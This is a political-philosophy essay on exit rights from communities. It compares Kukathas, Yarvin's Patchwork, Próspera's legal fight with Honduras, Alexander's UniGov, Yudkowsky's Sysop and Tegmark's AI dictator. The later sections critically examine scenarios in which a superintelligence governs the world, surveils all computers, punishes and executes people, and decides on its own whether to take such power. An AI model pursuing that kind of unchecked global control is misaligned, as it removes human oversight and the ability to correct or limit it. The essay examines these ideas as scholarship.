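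So Kukathas can answer without a superior power, but only by offering a right that nobody has a duty to enforce. In the Federation, the woman's freedom depends on her reaching the fence and on somebody beyond it taking her in. In his 2001 lecture, however, he approved of British courts that annulled forced marriages when the bride appealed. A court that can undo what a community has done is a superior power, at least in that matter, and a bride in the Federation would have no such court. The difference may be because he was discussing immigrants in an existing state in the lecture.

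An AI steward would be more likely to get the gate open. The Federation's advantage is that its communities are independent of one another, so if the trading city turned against the woman, she could try a third place.

### What it takes to be able to leave

Being allowed to leave a community may not be enough to make someone free. Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village where women have no other role. She has never wanted to live anywhere else and may not know that she could. He still counts her as free, because nobody would stop her from leaving and she has not rejected the life she has.

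Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, reply that Fatima is too easy a case because she is content. They imagine Meliha, who lives under the same rules and finds them outrageous. In the first version, she stays only because she does not know that other communities exist. In the second, she knows of one and wants to go there, but she would probably die on the journey, and if she arrived she would lack the skills to live decently. Nobody coerces her in either version, yet she lives in a way her conscience rejects, which is what Kukathas's theory was meant to prevent.

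In her exchange with Kukathas, Okin had made this point about real girls, citing ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities whose schools prepare boys only for a life of religious study and prepare girls to support them. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) she argued for "realistic" rights of exit. Girls in many traditional communities get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger, and learn from childhood that a good woman obeys. An equal legal right to leave is therefore worth less to these girls. By Hirschman's reasoning they also lose influence at home, because a wife who plainly cannot leave cannot credibly threaten to. Fagan concludes that some women effectively have no option to leave.

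The American political theorist William Galston, who is friendlier to traditional communities than Okin is, listed what a meaningful right to leave requires. People must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and other psychological coercion, and be fit to take part in at least one way of life besides the one they want to leave. Fatima may fail the first condition, while Meliha, once she has heard of the other community, fails the last. The boys in Okin's example could also meet every condition but the last, since a man can know and admire the trading city and still have no trade to practise there.

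Leslie Green's objection would stand even if leaving were fairly easy. Few people think a state may treat its citizens as it likes because they are free to emigrate. In *Rights of Exit* (1998), Green asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a country that the group's members need no right except exit. For a woman whose family, work and faith all belong to one community, leaving it may be riskier than emigrating. If Green is right, a steward that enforces only internal exit guarantees too little.

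Kukathas makes one fair point in reply, which is that outsiders who want to give a woman a voice deny her one if they dismiss her acceptance of her life as the product of her upbringing. Baccarini and Perhat agree that Fatima may live as she does, but they want her to have had the chance to assess that life. They compare her with a judge they call Meghan, who convicts a man in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden evidence from her.

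### The price of leaving a Hutterite colony

Kukathas accepts that leaving can be extremely costly but says, in a passage that Mises Review quotes, "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (p. 107). He points out that an employer who raises your pay to keep you makes it more expensive to resign but does not wrong you.

The example shows that not every cost of leaving is an injustice, but some may be. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political theorist Brian Barry sorted these costs into three kinds. Some are intrinsic. A Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments, and no government could change that. Others are associative, as when former friends refuse to dine with someone who has left. A government could perhaps punish them, but it should not, because they are free to choose their company. The rest are external costs, which the group may not legitimately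 impose, as when a church gets a former member sacked from an unrelated job. A liberal state may act against these.

Property is difficult to place in this scheme, as *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) shows. Hutterites hold all property in common. A colony expelled two members who had turned to another church, and they sued for a share of its assets. Canada's Supreme Court rejected their claim, a decision Green describes as upholding the group's religious autonomy. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion. The two men were expelled, but the same rule applies to members who choose to leave, so a man who has farmed with a colony for thirty years can leave at any time but takes no land or savings with him.

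The colony can argue that this cost is intrinsic, since a community that paid out shares would no longer hold its goods in common. If a hypothetical colony of 100 people owned property worth $20 million and each leaver could claim an equal share, ten people leaving together would take $2 million, and the colony might have to sell land to pay them. Members who disliked a decision could threaten to leave and demand cash. The leaver can answer that his work helped to buy the land, and that the colony is using his own earnings to keep him there. Both descriptions are accurate, and Barry's categories do not settle which argument should prevail.

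The Canadian courts could not avoid taking a side. Awarding the men a share would have rewritten the colony's rules, and refusing put the force of the state behind those rules. A later judgment, reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, relied on *Hofer* to hold that people who validly lose their membership also lose the right to live in the colony, which may require physically expelling them. In another case, a colony asked the courts to expel a man named Hofer and his supporters, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused in 1992 because the colony had not given him proper notice. Kukathas wants outsiders to leave communities alone, but a community that owns land needs somebody to decide who may stay on it, and whoever decides affects how much members lose by leaving.

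### Kukathas's reply, and a question about consistency

Kukathas returned to these criticisms a decade after the book, in *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012). The paper opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who wrote in favour of educating girls. Kartini says she could break with the old traditions, but her love for her parents binds her more strongly. No steward could remove that obstacle to leaving, and it would be sinister to try.

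*Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (Martínez Vera, 2013) sets out Kukathas's argument for a principle of "simple exit", under which groups may make demands on their members but have no recognised power to compel people to belong. Kukathas thinks reform should come from inside the group, and the state should step in only as a last resort, since it may make matters worse. Those who leave must have somewhere to go, so the wider society has to contain spaces where they can live in their own way. He concedes that this will not satisfy everyone, but says no other proposal will either.

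Kukathas answers the complaint that badly treated women lack the capacity to leave by saying that the worse a person's situation is, the stronger her incentive to get out. That seems to confuse wanting to leave with being able to. Meliha has a strong incentive to leave, but she still lacks a trade and a way across the desert. Martínez Vera likewise objects that Kukathas assumes abilities that many people never had the chance to develop.

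In the book Kukathas gave another defence, that the majority have consciences too. If they sincerely believe that schooling girls for life outside is wrong, a state that requires it forces them to act against their beliefs. Baccarini and Perhat answer that a claim to decide how other people shall live is different from a claim to live by one's own conscience. They also ask where the defence would stop. If conscience entitles the elders to keep a girl ignorant so that she stays, why does it not entitle them to lock the gate, or to attack the trading city if they think it sinful? Kukathas needs a principle that rules out violence by the elders, and conscience alone does not supply one. He could appeal to peace, or to toleration as something each community owes the others, but then a value other than conscience limits what communities may do.

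### How much a guarantor has to govern

Each obstacle to leaving calls for a different remedy, and most of the remedies require some power over the community:

| What keeps the woman in | What a guarantor can do | Power this takes |
|---|---|---|
| The elders want a neighbour to send her back | Refuse to help them | None inside the community |
| The elders lock the gate | Send officers when she calls | Entry by force |
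| She cannot call, or does not know that she may | Visit and speak to members in private | Regular inspection |
| She could not earn a living elsewhere | Require schooling | Control over what children learn |
| She would leave with nothing | Make the community or taxpayers pay | Control over property |

The Federation of Liberty provides only what is in the first row, plus rescue by an agent if she has managed to appoint one. Andrew Norton, reviewing Kukathas in *Policy*, shares much of his tolerance for illiberal groups but thinks that in rich countries everyone must at least get an education and have some other means of support. He warns that without real exit or some regulation, the archipelago might become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Scott Alexander's later version of the archipelago has compulsory classes about other communities, which belong in the fourth row.

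The conflict is most acute over schooling, because educating children well enough to leave a community can destroy it even when nobody attacks it. The philosopher Michael Otsuka proposed an archipelago in which even theocracies must teach children enough to choose freely among societies and to leave without harm to their welfare. He admitted that this duty could threaten such communities' survival. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that the communities' leaders would not fulfil the duty for long. Some central state would have to enforce it, and they ask how Otsuka's archipelago would then differ from an ordinary liberal state that tolerates a wide range of associations. They prefer the liberal state, which protects everyone's ability to choose a liberal life without obliging anyone to live one.

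Levy, in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, traces this disagreement to before liberalism began. One side sees churches, towns and families as shelters from the state, while the other sees them as small despotisms that the state can restrain. Levy thinks the two sides agree about the value of freedom but disagree about who is more likely to take it away. If so, the choice between them depends on facts about particular communities and guarantors, and no general ranking of conscience and autonomy will settle it.

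Those facts might be different with an AI steward. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, objects to reform by the state partly because the state is not "an abstract, benign actor". In Israel, for example, a mostly Jewish legislature would be rewriting Muslim family law. An AI would belong to no rival religion, though it could carry the assumptions of the people who built it. It might also guarantee exit with less interference. For example, it could ask every adult in private once a year whether she wants to leave, and provide transport if she does. That would reach Meliha, though it would require a visit that the elders cannot refuse. It would not help Fatima's daughter, who needs several years of teaching before the question means much to her.

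During those years somebody must decide what the child learns. Kukathas recalls that well-meaning Australian governments used such a power to take Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and raise them in white foster homes, partly so that they would get an education they might otherwise have missed. The governments did not foresee the trauma to the children and their parents, and began to end the practice only in the 1970s. Compulsory schooling is far milder, but it too lets an outside authority overrule parents about what their child needs.

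## Yarvin's Patchwork and the Honduran charter city Próspera

Like Kukathas, Curtis Yarvin puts no authority above his communities, but he relies on their owners' desire for profit, where Kukathas relied on toleration. He described the scheme in four blog posts in 2008 as Mencius Moldbug. Princeton University Library holds a lightly edited version, Moldbug's *Patchwork* (2008), and *Patchwork, A Reader*, by Cave Complex, reprints the posts with notes. AI researchers also use "patchwork" for a different idea, an artificial general intelligence made up of many systems.

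Yarvin wants tens or even hundreds of thousands of small sovereign countries to replace existing governments. He calls each territory a patch, and the company that owns and governs it a realm. Residents would have no vote, and in his view anyone who dislikes the government should move. Yarvin uses Hirschman's terms to describe this as all exit and no voice. He takes inspiration from ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Europe before 1914, where civilisation flourished under many rival rulers.

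### Countries run as companies

Yarvin's main example is San Francisco under a company he calls Friscorp. Its shareholders appoint a chief executive, the Delegate, who has total power over the city. A majority of them can dismiss the Delegate at any time for any reason. Friscorp makes its money from the land, probably through a property tax. Each owner names the value of her property, pays a percentage of it in tax, and must sell to anyone who offers that price, so an owner who understates the value may have to sell for less than the property is worth. Friscorp sets the tax rate that brings in the most money. That rate will be lower if residents can easily leave, because a high tax would drive them out.

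Newcomers sign a covenant with the realm. They promise to behave, and the realm promises to protect them and to let them leave whenever they like, with their property, for any other realm that will accept them. They cannot enforce the realm's promises, because the realm appoints the arbitrator in a dispute, and the Delegate hears the final appeal and may suspend the covenant. The right to leave is therefore revocable, as Yarvin acknowledges.

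Yarvin doesn't add a steward to enforce the covenants because he thinks that would only move the problem to the steward. He compares limited government to a perpetual-motion machine, since final authority in any organisation always rests with people rather than rules. If a supreme court could hold the government to the law, the court would be the sovereign. By the same reasoning, an authority that could force every realm to let its residents leave would be the real government of the world, and everyone would depend on its goodwill. This is the third premise of the no-exit objection, and Yarvin allows no exceptions to it.

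Patchwork therefore has no steward. The realms agree on rules for shared things such as the oceans, and occasionally vote to change them, but they have no permanent common institution. Yarvin considers a merger into one big state one way the system could fail. If rivalry between sovereigns can protect exit by itself, people have much less reason to accept the risk of a central enforcer.

### What a realm loses by locking people in

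Yarvin grants that a realm with enough barbed wire and minefields could enslave its residents, but he expects it would lose money because tourists would stay away, nobody would move in, and the captives would work sullenly. His example is North Korea, which was more industrialised than the South before the Korean War but, he implies, is less valuable land today.

Some invented figures show when this reasoning works. Suppose an honest realm earns $1 billion a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those earnings are worth $20 billion today ($1 billion divided by 0.05). If the realm locked the gates, it could seize its residents' savings at once, but would then earn only $0.3 billion a year, worth $6 billion today. Locking the gates pays only if the savings exceed the $14 billion difference.

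Now suppose the realm is in decline and expects to earn only $0.4 billion a year by honest means, an income stream worth $8 billion. Locking the gates becomes profitable once the savings exceed $2 billion. A good reputation is worth less to a realm with poor prospects, so the profit motive protects exit least in the realms people most want to leave.

North Korea also counts against Yarvin. Its rulers have stopped their people from leaving for more than seventy years, despite having a far richer rival next door. He could reply that they care more about staying in power than about money, and that shareholders would have sold long ago. But then the protection depends on every realm's owners caring mostly about money. If the woman's farming community owned its own patch, the elders might hold the shares and gladly take a loss to keep her.

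The arrangement also depends on residents being profitable to keep. Yarvin says that if the Delegate could profit by exterminating the population and bringing in a richer one, the shareholders would dismiss any Delegate who refused. He argues that this would not be profitable, which is probably true of a city that depends on its residents' work but less certain of a realm where machines do the work.

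### Locks on the weapons

The shareholders have to be able to dismiss a Delegate who commands an army, so Yarvin proposes that no weapon should work without a coded authorisation. The authorisations pass from a master key through the Delegate and the officers to each gun, and the shareholders must regularly renew the Delegate's authorisation. If the Delegate rebels, they appoint somebody else, and only the troops who stay loyal then have working weapons.

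Yarvin proposes secret sharing so that no single shareholder holds the master key. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented the technique independently in 1979. In Shamir's version, the key is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each shareholder receives a different point on the line. A single shareholder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. Any two shareholders can draw the line through their points and read off the key.

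Using a curve can raise the number of shareholders needed to recover the key. Three points determine a parabola, and *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. A realm with 1,000 shares could use a curve of degree 500 and assign one point to each share. The holders of any 501 shares, a bare majority, could then recover the key, but the holders of only 500 could not.

This may be a good way to stop an executive from seizing power, provided that nobody tampers with the locks. It gives residents no control, because they hold no keys. Yarvin would even consider barring them from owning shares, since they might vote for policies that benefited them at the other owners' expense. The mathematics would work equally well if residents held some of the points, so that the realm could not arm its guards without the residents' cooperation, but Yarvin leaves them out because he wants undivided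 ownership.

Friscorp would also record everyone's genes and irises, and every car would report who was in it. Yarvin wants this surveillance to abolish crime and border queues, but a realm that decided to stop its residents from leaving could use it to find them.

### Who has to take people in?

No realm has to admit anyone. Friscorp would accept people who are not dangerous and can afford to live in San Francisco. As in Nozick's model, a man too ill to work might not be admitted anywhere.

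Yarvin uses the term "wards" for people who cannot earn a living and whom no other realm will take. After joking about turning them into fuel for buses, he proposes sealing each one permanently in a cell with a virtual-reality headset, as a "humane alternative to genocide". A charity could adopt a ward first, and would then have authority over him. Yarvin thinks San Francisco would never have more than a few thousand wards, but other regions might have very many. A ward in a cell would have no external exit, even though no single authority would govern the world.

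The right to leave belongs to whoever signed the covenant. Yarvin favours the Roman rule that the head of a household answers for his dependants and has authority over them, and he sees no business reason for Friscorp to interfere in family life. So if the woman in the farming community were still her father's dependant, the covenant would protect his right to leave and take her with him.

### Collusion, merger and conquest

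Competition also fails if the realms collude. Ten thousand realms would find it hard to keep a secret agreement on taxes, because any one of them could gain by breaking it and attracting the others' residents. But a family that can afford to move only fifty miles has perhaps a dozen realms to choose from, and a dozen could agree more easily. They could also agree to return one another's fugitives. Yarvin allows that the right to leave may not cover people facing criminal proceedings, so a realm could keep residents from leaving by making it a crime to go before repaying the cost of their schooling.

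Realms could also merge. Suppose two neighbouring realms each earn $1 billion a year while they compete, and would earn $3 billion between them under one owner. A buyer could pay both sets of shareholders more than their shares are worth and still make a profit. Yarvin wants to prevent such mergers, but the realms cannot control who buys their shares. He proposes that each realm promise its residents, in the covenant, that it will remain independently owned. He concedes that a realm could break this promise too, though usually not profitably. The promise is also hard to check, because Yarvin wants the shareholders to be anonymous. A resident who moved from one realm to the other might never discover that the same people owned both.

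Yarvin expects deterrence to prevent conquest. He argues that war is rarely profitable, that a realm can easily raise an attacker's costs, and that other realms' disapproval would frighten away the attacker's own residents. He expects profit-seeking realms to understand this and gradually disarm until their armies are little more than police forces. He accepts that a realm would attack if it were profitable. A small patch beside a large one would therefore need allies, but no realm has to help another. Yarvin replies that a realm that refused would lose more in reputation than it saved.

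His historical models are discouraging on this point. Macedon subdued the Greek cities, and he admits that fourteenth-century Italy was very unstable. He blames irrational rulers for many wars, but his closest precedent for a realm is the chartered trading company, and one such company, the English East India Company, conquered Bengal after 1757 and collected its taxes. The conquest was not a simple commercial success, since the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, but Bengal remained under Company rule.

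### The safeguards Yarvin once thought essential

Yarvin later became a supporter of Donald Trump. In *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that this betrays the earlier writings, which warned that a populist strongman would be worse than ordinary democracy. According to Alexander, the early Yarvin thought autocracy could work only with three safeguards:

- The ruler must not win power in an election or need anyone's approval to keep it, because a ruler with supporters to reward will govern for them.
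- A board of directors, whose own money depends on the country's success, must be able to remove him.
- His country must be one of many city-states, with few barriers to people or capital moving between them.

The cryptographic weapons support the first two, because the ruler doesn't need to win his army's favor and the board can still defeat him. The board comes from Yarvin's other writings. In the second Patchwork post, he abolishes it as one more thing that could go wrong and leaves the shareholders in direct control.

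Alexander lists sixteen tests that Yarvin once set for a trustworthy regime, including shareholder control, locked weapons and a refusal to hold ordinary elected office. By his count, the Trump administration passes none. Alexander mainly uses this to charge Yarvin with inconsistency, but another of his arguments applies to Patchwork itself. Yarvin often says that companies are well run because one person is in charge. Alexander replies that a chief executive pays shareholders their dividends because a government would punish him if he kept the money. Companies can do without checks and balances because the state above them supplies the law. A sovereign company has no state above it, so the locks on its weapons must fully replace courts and police.

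Alexander asks what would stop the ruler from arresting the directors and torturing the key out of them. He suggests they could live abroad, or cryptography could hide who they are. If they lived abroad, Yarvin's check on the ruler would work because the ruler couldn't reach them. A single world authority would remove that protection.

### A zone with a sovereign above it

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, resembles one of Yarvin's realms because a private company runs it under special laws, but Honduras is sovereign over the island. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is hostile to such zones, traces them to the American economist Paul Romer's idea of charter cities, new cities with their own rules. The Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow them in 2011. Opponents brought more than fifty legal challenges, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the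 scheme down for violating national sovereignty and the form of government. In December Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had ruled against it.

Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013 and later that year passed a new law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. Investors could run these zones with their own taxes, courts and police. A committee appointed by the government supervised them. According to Tercera Información, it was filled with allies of President Juan Orlando Hernández. Próspera was the first zone to open, nearly seven years later, with backing from venture funds linked to Peter Thiel and Sam Altman.

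Investors in a new city need to know that its rules will last. Próspera's owners say that Honduras promised them fifty years of legal stability, but the promise lasted less than nine years. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law authorizing them. Congress never held the second vote it needed to remove the zones from the constitution, but in September 2024 the Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional with retroactive effect.

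Honduras held final power, and nothing inside the country stopped it from withdrawing the guarantee. It had good reasons to withdraw it, since Congress had obtained the guarantee by removing judges, and Hondurans then voted for a candidate who promised to end it. If the guarantee had been irrevocable, a Congress that had just defied the Supreme Court could have bound voters for half a century. Anyone who wants a steward to make unbreakable guarantees needs to say who may make them and what happens if they turn out to be bad.

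### The claim Honduras could not cancel

In December 2022 Próspera's owners took their case to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. They claimed about $10.7 billion, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP, under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic.

Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued because under ICSID's founding treaty a country that leaves remains bound by any consent to arbitration it has already given. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone through the Honduran courts first. Honduras could repeal its own law, and its court could declare the zones void, but neither step could end the arbitration.

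El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reports that the claim was still going ahead in June 2026 and that Próspera was consolidating its hold on its land in Roatán despite the Supreme Court's rulings. Honduras returned to ICSID on 16 August, which El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) explains as an attempt to restore confidence and attract foreign investment. This partly supports Yarvin's view that sovereigns suffer for breaking promises and have a reason to repair their reputations. But Honduras returned only after a change of government, and without restoring what it had taken away. Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) notes that the zones were still legally void in September.

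That month Gabriela Castellanos, the head of Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council, called the court's ruling a starting point and asked for talks on the unsettled issues (Ortega 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*). By late October Tercera Información was describing a renewed push for the zones and popular protests against it.

So Próspera's owners did have recourse outside Honduras after the country withdrew its guarantee, but that recourse is limited. The tribunal may award money, but it cannot restore the zone's right to govern itself. The claim belongs to the foreign investor, so a shopkeeper who moved to Próspera for its laws has no share in it. An outside tribunal can also refuse to hear a claim. In October 2026 ICSID found that it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim against Honduras by the Mexican company JLL Capital, according to Sarmiento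 (2026), in *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en disputa internacional*.

A claimant who wins against a state may still need foreign courts to collect the money. If Honduras lost and refused to pay, Próspera's owners could ask courts in other countries to seize Honduran property there, although state immunity would protect much of it. If a steward governed the whole world, there would be no foreign courts. The steward could set up a tribunal and promise to obey it, but a claimant who won would still depend on the steward to pay.

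## Alexander's Archipelago and Tegmark's AI dictator

Yarvin left out a common enforcer because he thought it would become the real government of the world. Scott Alexander accepted one in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. His system resembles Nozick's framework, but its central authority has many more duties.

Alexander starts with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, a tobacco billboard is harmless, even though it leads some people to smoke who otherwise would not. If indirect harms count too, almost anything could be banned. Opponents of gay marriage can argue that it spreads disease, and opponents of religious schools can argue that the pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes. Alexander thinks such disputes never end, so he would let people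 who agree about them live together under their own rules.

### A wizard founds a government

In his story, a wizard reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Most colonies have a charter that sets out their ideals and system of government, which can be anything from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. The founders include religious conservatives, social-justice activists, believers in unregulated capitalism, and dieters who want to ban open boxes of doughnuts. The wizard does not want to rule the colonies, but he wants to stop them from fighting, so he unites them under a government called UniGov, which he then gives more tasks.

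Every community contributes to UniGov's army, which stops anyone from invading a neighbour. The army has to be stronger than any one community, and preferably stronger than any alliance of them, so UniGov can overpower its members even before it takes on any other role.

UniGov also handles spillovers. If some communities emit so much carbon that global warming threatens the others, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the army if they refuse. It therefore has to decide how much each community may emit, and which other effects on neighboring communities are bad enough to forbid. The religious conservatives might complain that visitors to a permissive island bring diseases home. Alexander wanted to escape this kind of argument about indirect harm, but it recurs here between communities, with UniGov as the judge.

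UniGov must also keep out media that a community doesn't want. Nobody may broadcast images that objectify women to a community that rejects such images, or import televisions to people who want to live without modern technology. To enforce this, UniGov must inspect the signals and cargo that pass between islands. Alexander lets each community, rather than each member, decide how much outside contact to allow. If the elders of the farming community want to block news from the trading city and the young woman wants to receive it, UniGov enforces the elders' choice.

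Alexander considers children UniGov's most important task. In his example, the daughter of conservative Christians turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket, and fly to a lesbian community the next day. If anyone uses the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". The punishment is comically exaggerated, but even a milder one would require UniGov to decide what counts as coercion. A father who locks the door plainly coerces her, but it is less clear whether a father who threatens never to speak to her again does.

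UniGov runs a capital city that admits anyone who wants to live there, so a person whom every other community rejects still has somewhere to go. This makes Alexander's right to leave considerably more valuable than Nozick's or Yarvin's, since neither offered such a place.

A young child may not know she can leave, or may believe leaving would be wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to all children, whatever other schooling they receive. The teacher describes the other communities, presents "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and explains where to ask for a ticket. In a community that has shut out all other contact, this teacher may be the only person who can tell a child what lies outside, so UniGov would control both the way out and what children know about it. The teacher's list of alternatives always begins with the capital, so UniGov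 also competes for residents with the communities it regulates.

The last task concerns people who move to avoid paying for what they have received. Suppose a community spends $200,000 on each child's education and recovers it through an extra $5,000 a year in tax over forty years of adult life. A family could arrive for the schooling and leave once the children have grown up. Alexander suggests that UniGov could charge such people a higher tax in their new homes and pass the money to the community they left. He recognises that this might force the lesbian daughter to subsidise the Christians who oppressed her, and suggests that perhaps UniGov should keep the money instead. Either way, UniGov would guarantee free movement while charging some people for moving. It would have to judge their motives and track where they live and what they earn. If it kept the money, it would also have a financial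 incentive to judge their motives to be bad.

Alexander still writes that "UniGov does very very little" and calls it a perfect night-watchman state, another name for Nozick's minimal state. Later in the essay, while discussing racial segregation, he adds taxes to redistribute money from richer communities to poorer ones. Most of these tasks address a real problem that Nozick left open. But an authority that performs all of them has an army, cargo inspectors, a school system, and records of where people live and what they earn, which are also the tools it would need to stop people from leaving.

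### Who controls UniGov?

Alexander describes no constitution, election or court that could restrain UniGov. In a passage that begins "In my fantasy", he says its citizens are extraordinarily patriotic and mostly happy to pay its taxes. The kind wizard who chose UniGov's tasks could presumably strike it down if it became corrupt, but then he would still hold final power, and everyone would depend on his staying kind.

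Alexander's story includes a place beyond UniGov's reach, a "barbaric outside world" against which the islands stand for civilisation. He does not describe anyone fleeing there, but people could, and an AI steward that governed the whole earth would remove that option.

In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critic on the forum LessWrong asks who would volunteer for the army, who would command it, and who would choose the teachers and write the curriculum. The critic supposes that UniGov's legitimacy comes from controlling the army, and calls the arrangement taxation without representation. The critic also argues that the islands would be largely irrelevant because the government would decide everything important.

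That last charge goes too far, since the islands would still decide how their residents live from day to day. The questions about control are fair, and the commenters who defended Alexander did not answer them. One replied that no model transfers fully to the real world, and that a model is useful if it clarifies something. Another read the essay as a way to judge whether a change, such as Texas or California leaving the United States, would bring the world closer to the Archipelago. This is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it offers little to somebody who wants to build a real UniGov.

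Alexander did not propose to build an archipelago. He says the world lacks the empty land his story depends on, and he doubts that people would use their right to leave. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and many say they would prefer Canada's policies, yet few move for political reasons. They stay because of their property, friends, family and jobs. He expects more from voluntary subcultures, especially online, where people can choose their company without moving.

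*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay on Substack, proposes containing the enforcer by giving it only one job. The essayist describes UniGov as a body that only protects the right to leave, and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The essayist argues that if campaigners used the IAEA to promote feminism in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would end up with nuclear weapons. People who think a problem is urgent enough to need a central authority should therefore want that authority to work only on that problem.

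Alexander's UniGov also does many other things. The IAEA is a poor guide to how it would behave. The agency has no army, and Alexander grants that powerful countries can ignore it. Its members can hold it to its mandate because some of them are much stronger than it is, whereas UniGov has to be stronger than its members. Alexander's other example is the United States federal government, which began with a short list of powers and a constitutional amendment reserving the rest. He himself says that Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression to break through those limits.

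A narrow mandate makes abuses easier to recognise. If UniGov may only protect the right to leave, everyone can see that banning a religion exceeds its mandate, whereas a general duty to prevent spillovers would give it an excuse. But recognising an abuse helps only people who can do something about it. UniGov may also need broad means to carry out a narrow mandate, because protecting exit alone could require an embassy, a teacher and the threat of force in every community.

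### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Thirteen years before Alexander's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence as the enforcer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator". It would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and he described it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

Yudkowsky reached this idea by asking what was wrong with a world with no enforcer. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), most people live as software in independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky thought such a world would face one of two dangers, depending on whether attack or defence was easier.

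If attack is easier than defense, peace lasts only until somebody builds an aggressive AI. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI independently has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among 300 is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

If defence is easier, the rulers of a polis could create and torture trillions of victims behind walls that nobody could break. Yudkowsky calls this a "hell polis". It is a harder case for Kukathas than the farming community, because a prisoner in a hell polis could not climb a fence to escape, and a sympathetic neighbour could not get in.

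The Sysop would prevent both. People could have almost anything they asked for, including help to become superintelligent themselves, but the Sysop would refuse to kill anyone or to alter anyone against their will. It could do this unnoticed. A person who disliked interference could do whatever he wanted with his own property, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the command would fail. Communities might run their own "Sysop skins", which would work like operating systems on top of the Sysop's. Yudkowsky doubted this version because it did not seem strange enough to be a real future.

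The Sysop would mainly prevent people from harming others without consent, but it would also stop them from using more than their share of the solar system's resources. Yudkowsky suggests dividing the available mass equally among everyone alive at the start, and requiring anyone who creates a new person to give that person at least a minimum amount. A woman whose share could support a hundred minds at the minimum could make at most ninety-nine copies of herself. There is good reason for the rule, because software can copy itself fast enough to make everyone poor, but it gives the Sysop authority over property and reproduction as well as violence. To make sure nobody tortured an AI on a home computer, the Sysop would also need to know what every computer was doing.

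Everyone would choose between becoming software and staying on Earth in a human body, but Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to be present either way, so nobody could choose to live without it.

He was not very worried that the Sysop would abuse this position. He argued that humans tend to abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that an AI need not share the tendency. He also left the decision to create a Sysop to the AI itself. He reasoned that if no single entity can be trusted with so much power, a well-designed AI would recognise this and leave room for independent civilisations. This safeguard works only if the AI is already trustworthy, because a badly designed one would have no reason to do so.

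In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the analysis by Yudkowsky's institute neglected the role of politics in making AI safe. The objection applies strongly to the Sysop, since the people who would live under it get no vote on whether it should exist. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* mentions that Yudkowsky now wants a global law restricting AI research.

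### Life in Tegmark's sectors

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes daily life under a comparable AI. His "benevolent dictator" is one of twelve futures that he sketches without recommending any. In it, a superintelligence runs the world, has abolished poverty and disease, and tries to make humans flourish according to a subtle definition of flourishing. Because people want different things, it has divided the earth into sectors for learning, art, wild parties, computer games, nature and traditional farming, along with a strict sector for each of many religions.

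Universal rules forbid harming other people, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Most sectors add local rules, though residents of the libertarian sector are proud of having none. The AI carries out every punishment, including those for breaking local rules, because a human who punished another would be breaking the rule against harm. Everyone has a bracelet or an implant that the AI can use to watch, punish, sedate or execute them.

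Tegmark gives the example of two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving the sector forever. If they leave, they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The choice protects them from the sector's law, which is more than a dissenter gets in many countries, but leaving is also a punishment because they cannot keep both their relationship and their home. People in the prison sector, where rule-breakers go for retraining if the AI does not kill them at once, cannot choose to leave.

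In other respects the women in this world can leave more easily than people in any of the earlier proposals. The AI teaches every child about the other sectors and their right to move there. Travel is quick, and the AI provides for everyone's material needs wherever they live. The woman from the farming community would not need savings, a trade or her elders' permission. But Tegmark writes that people are "initially" free to move between sectors, and he does not explain what happens later. The all-powerful AI could therefore end the right to leave without contradicting his description.

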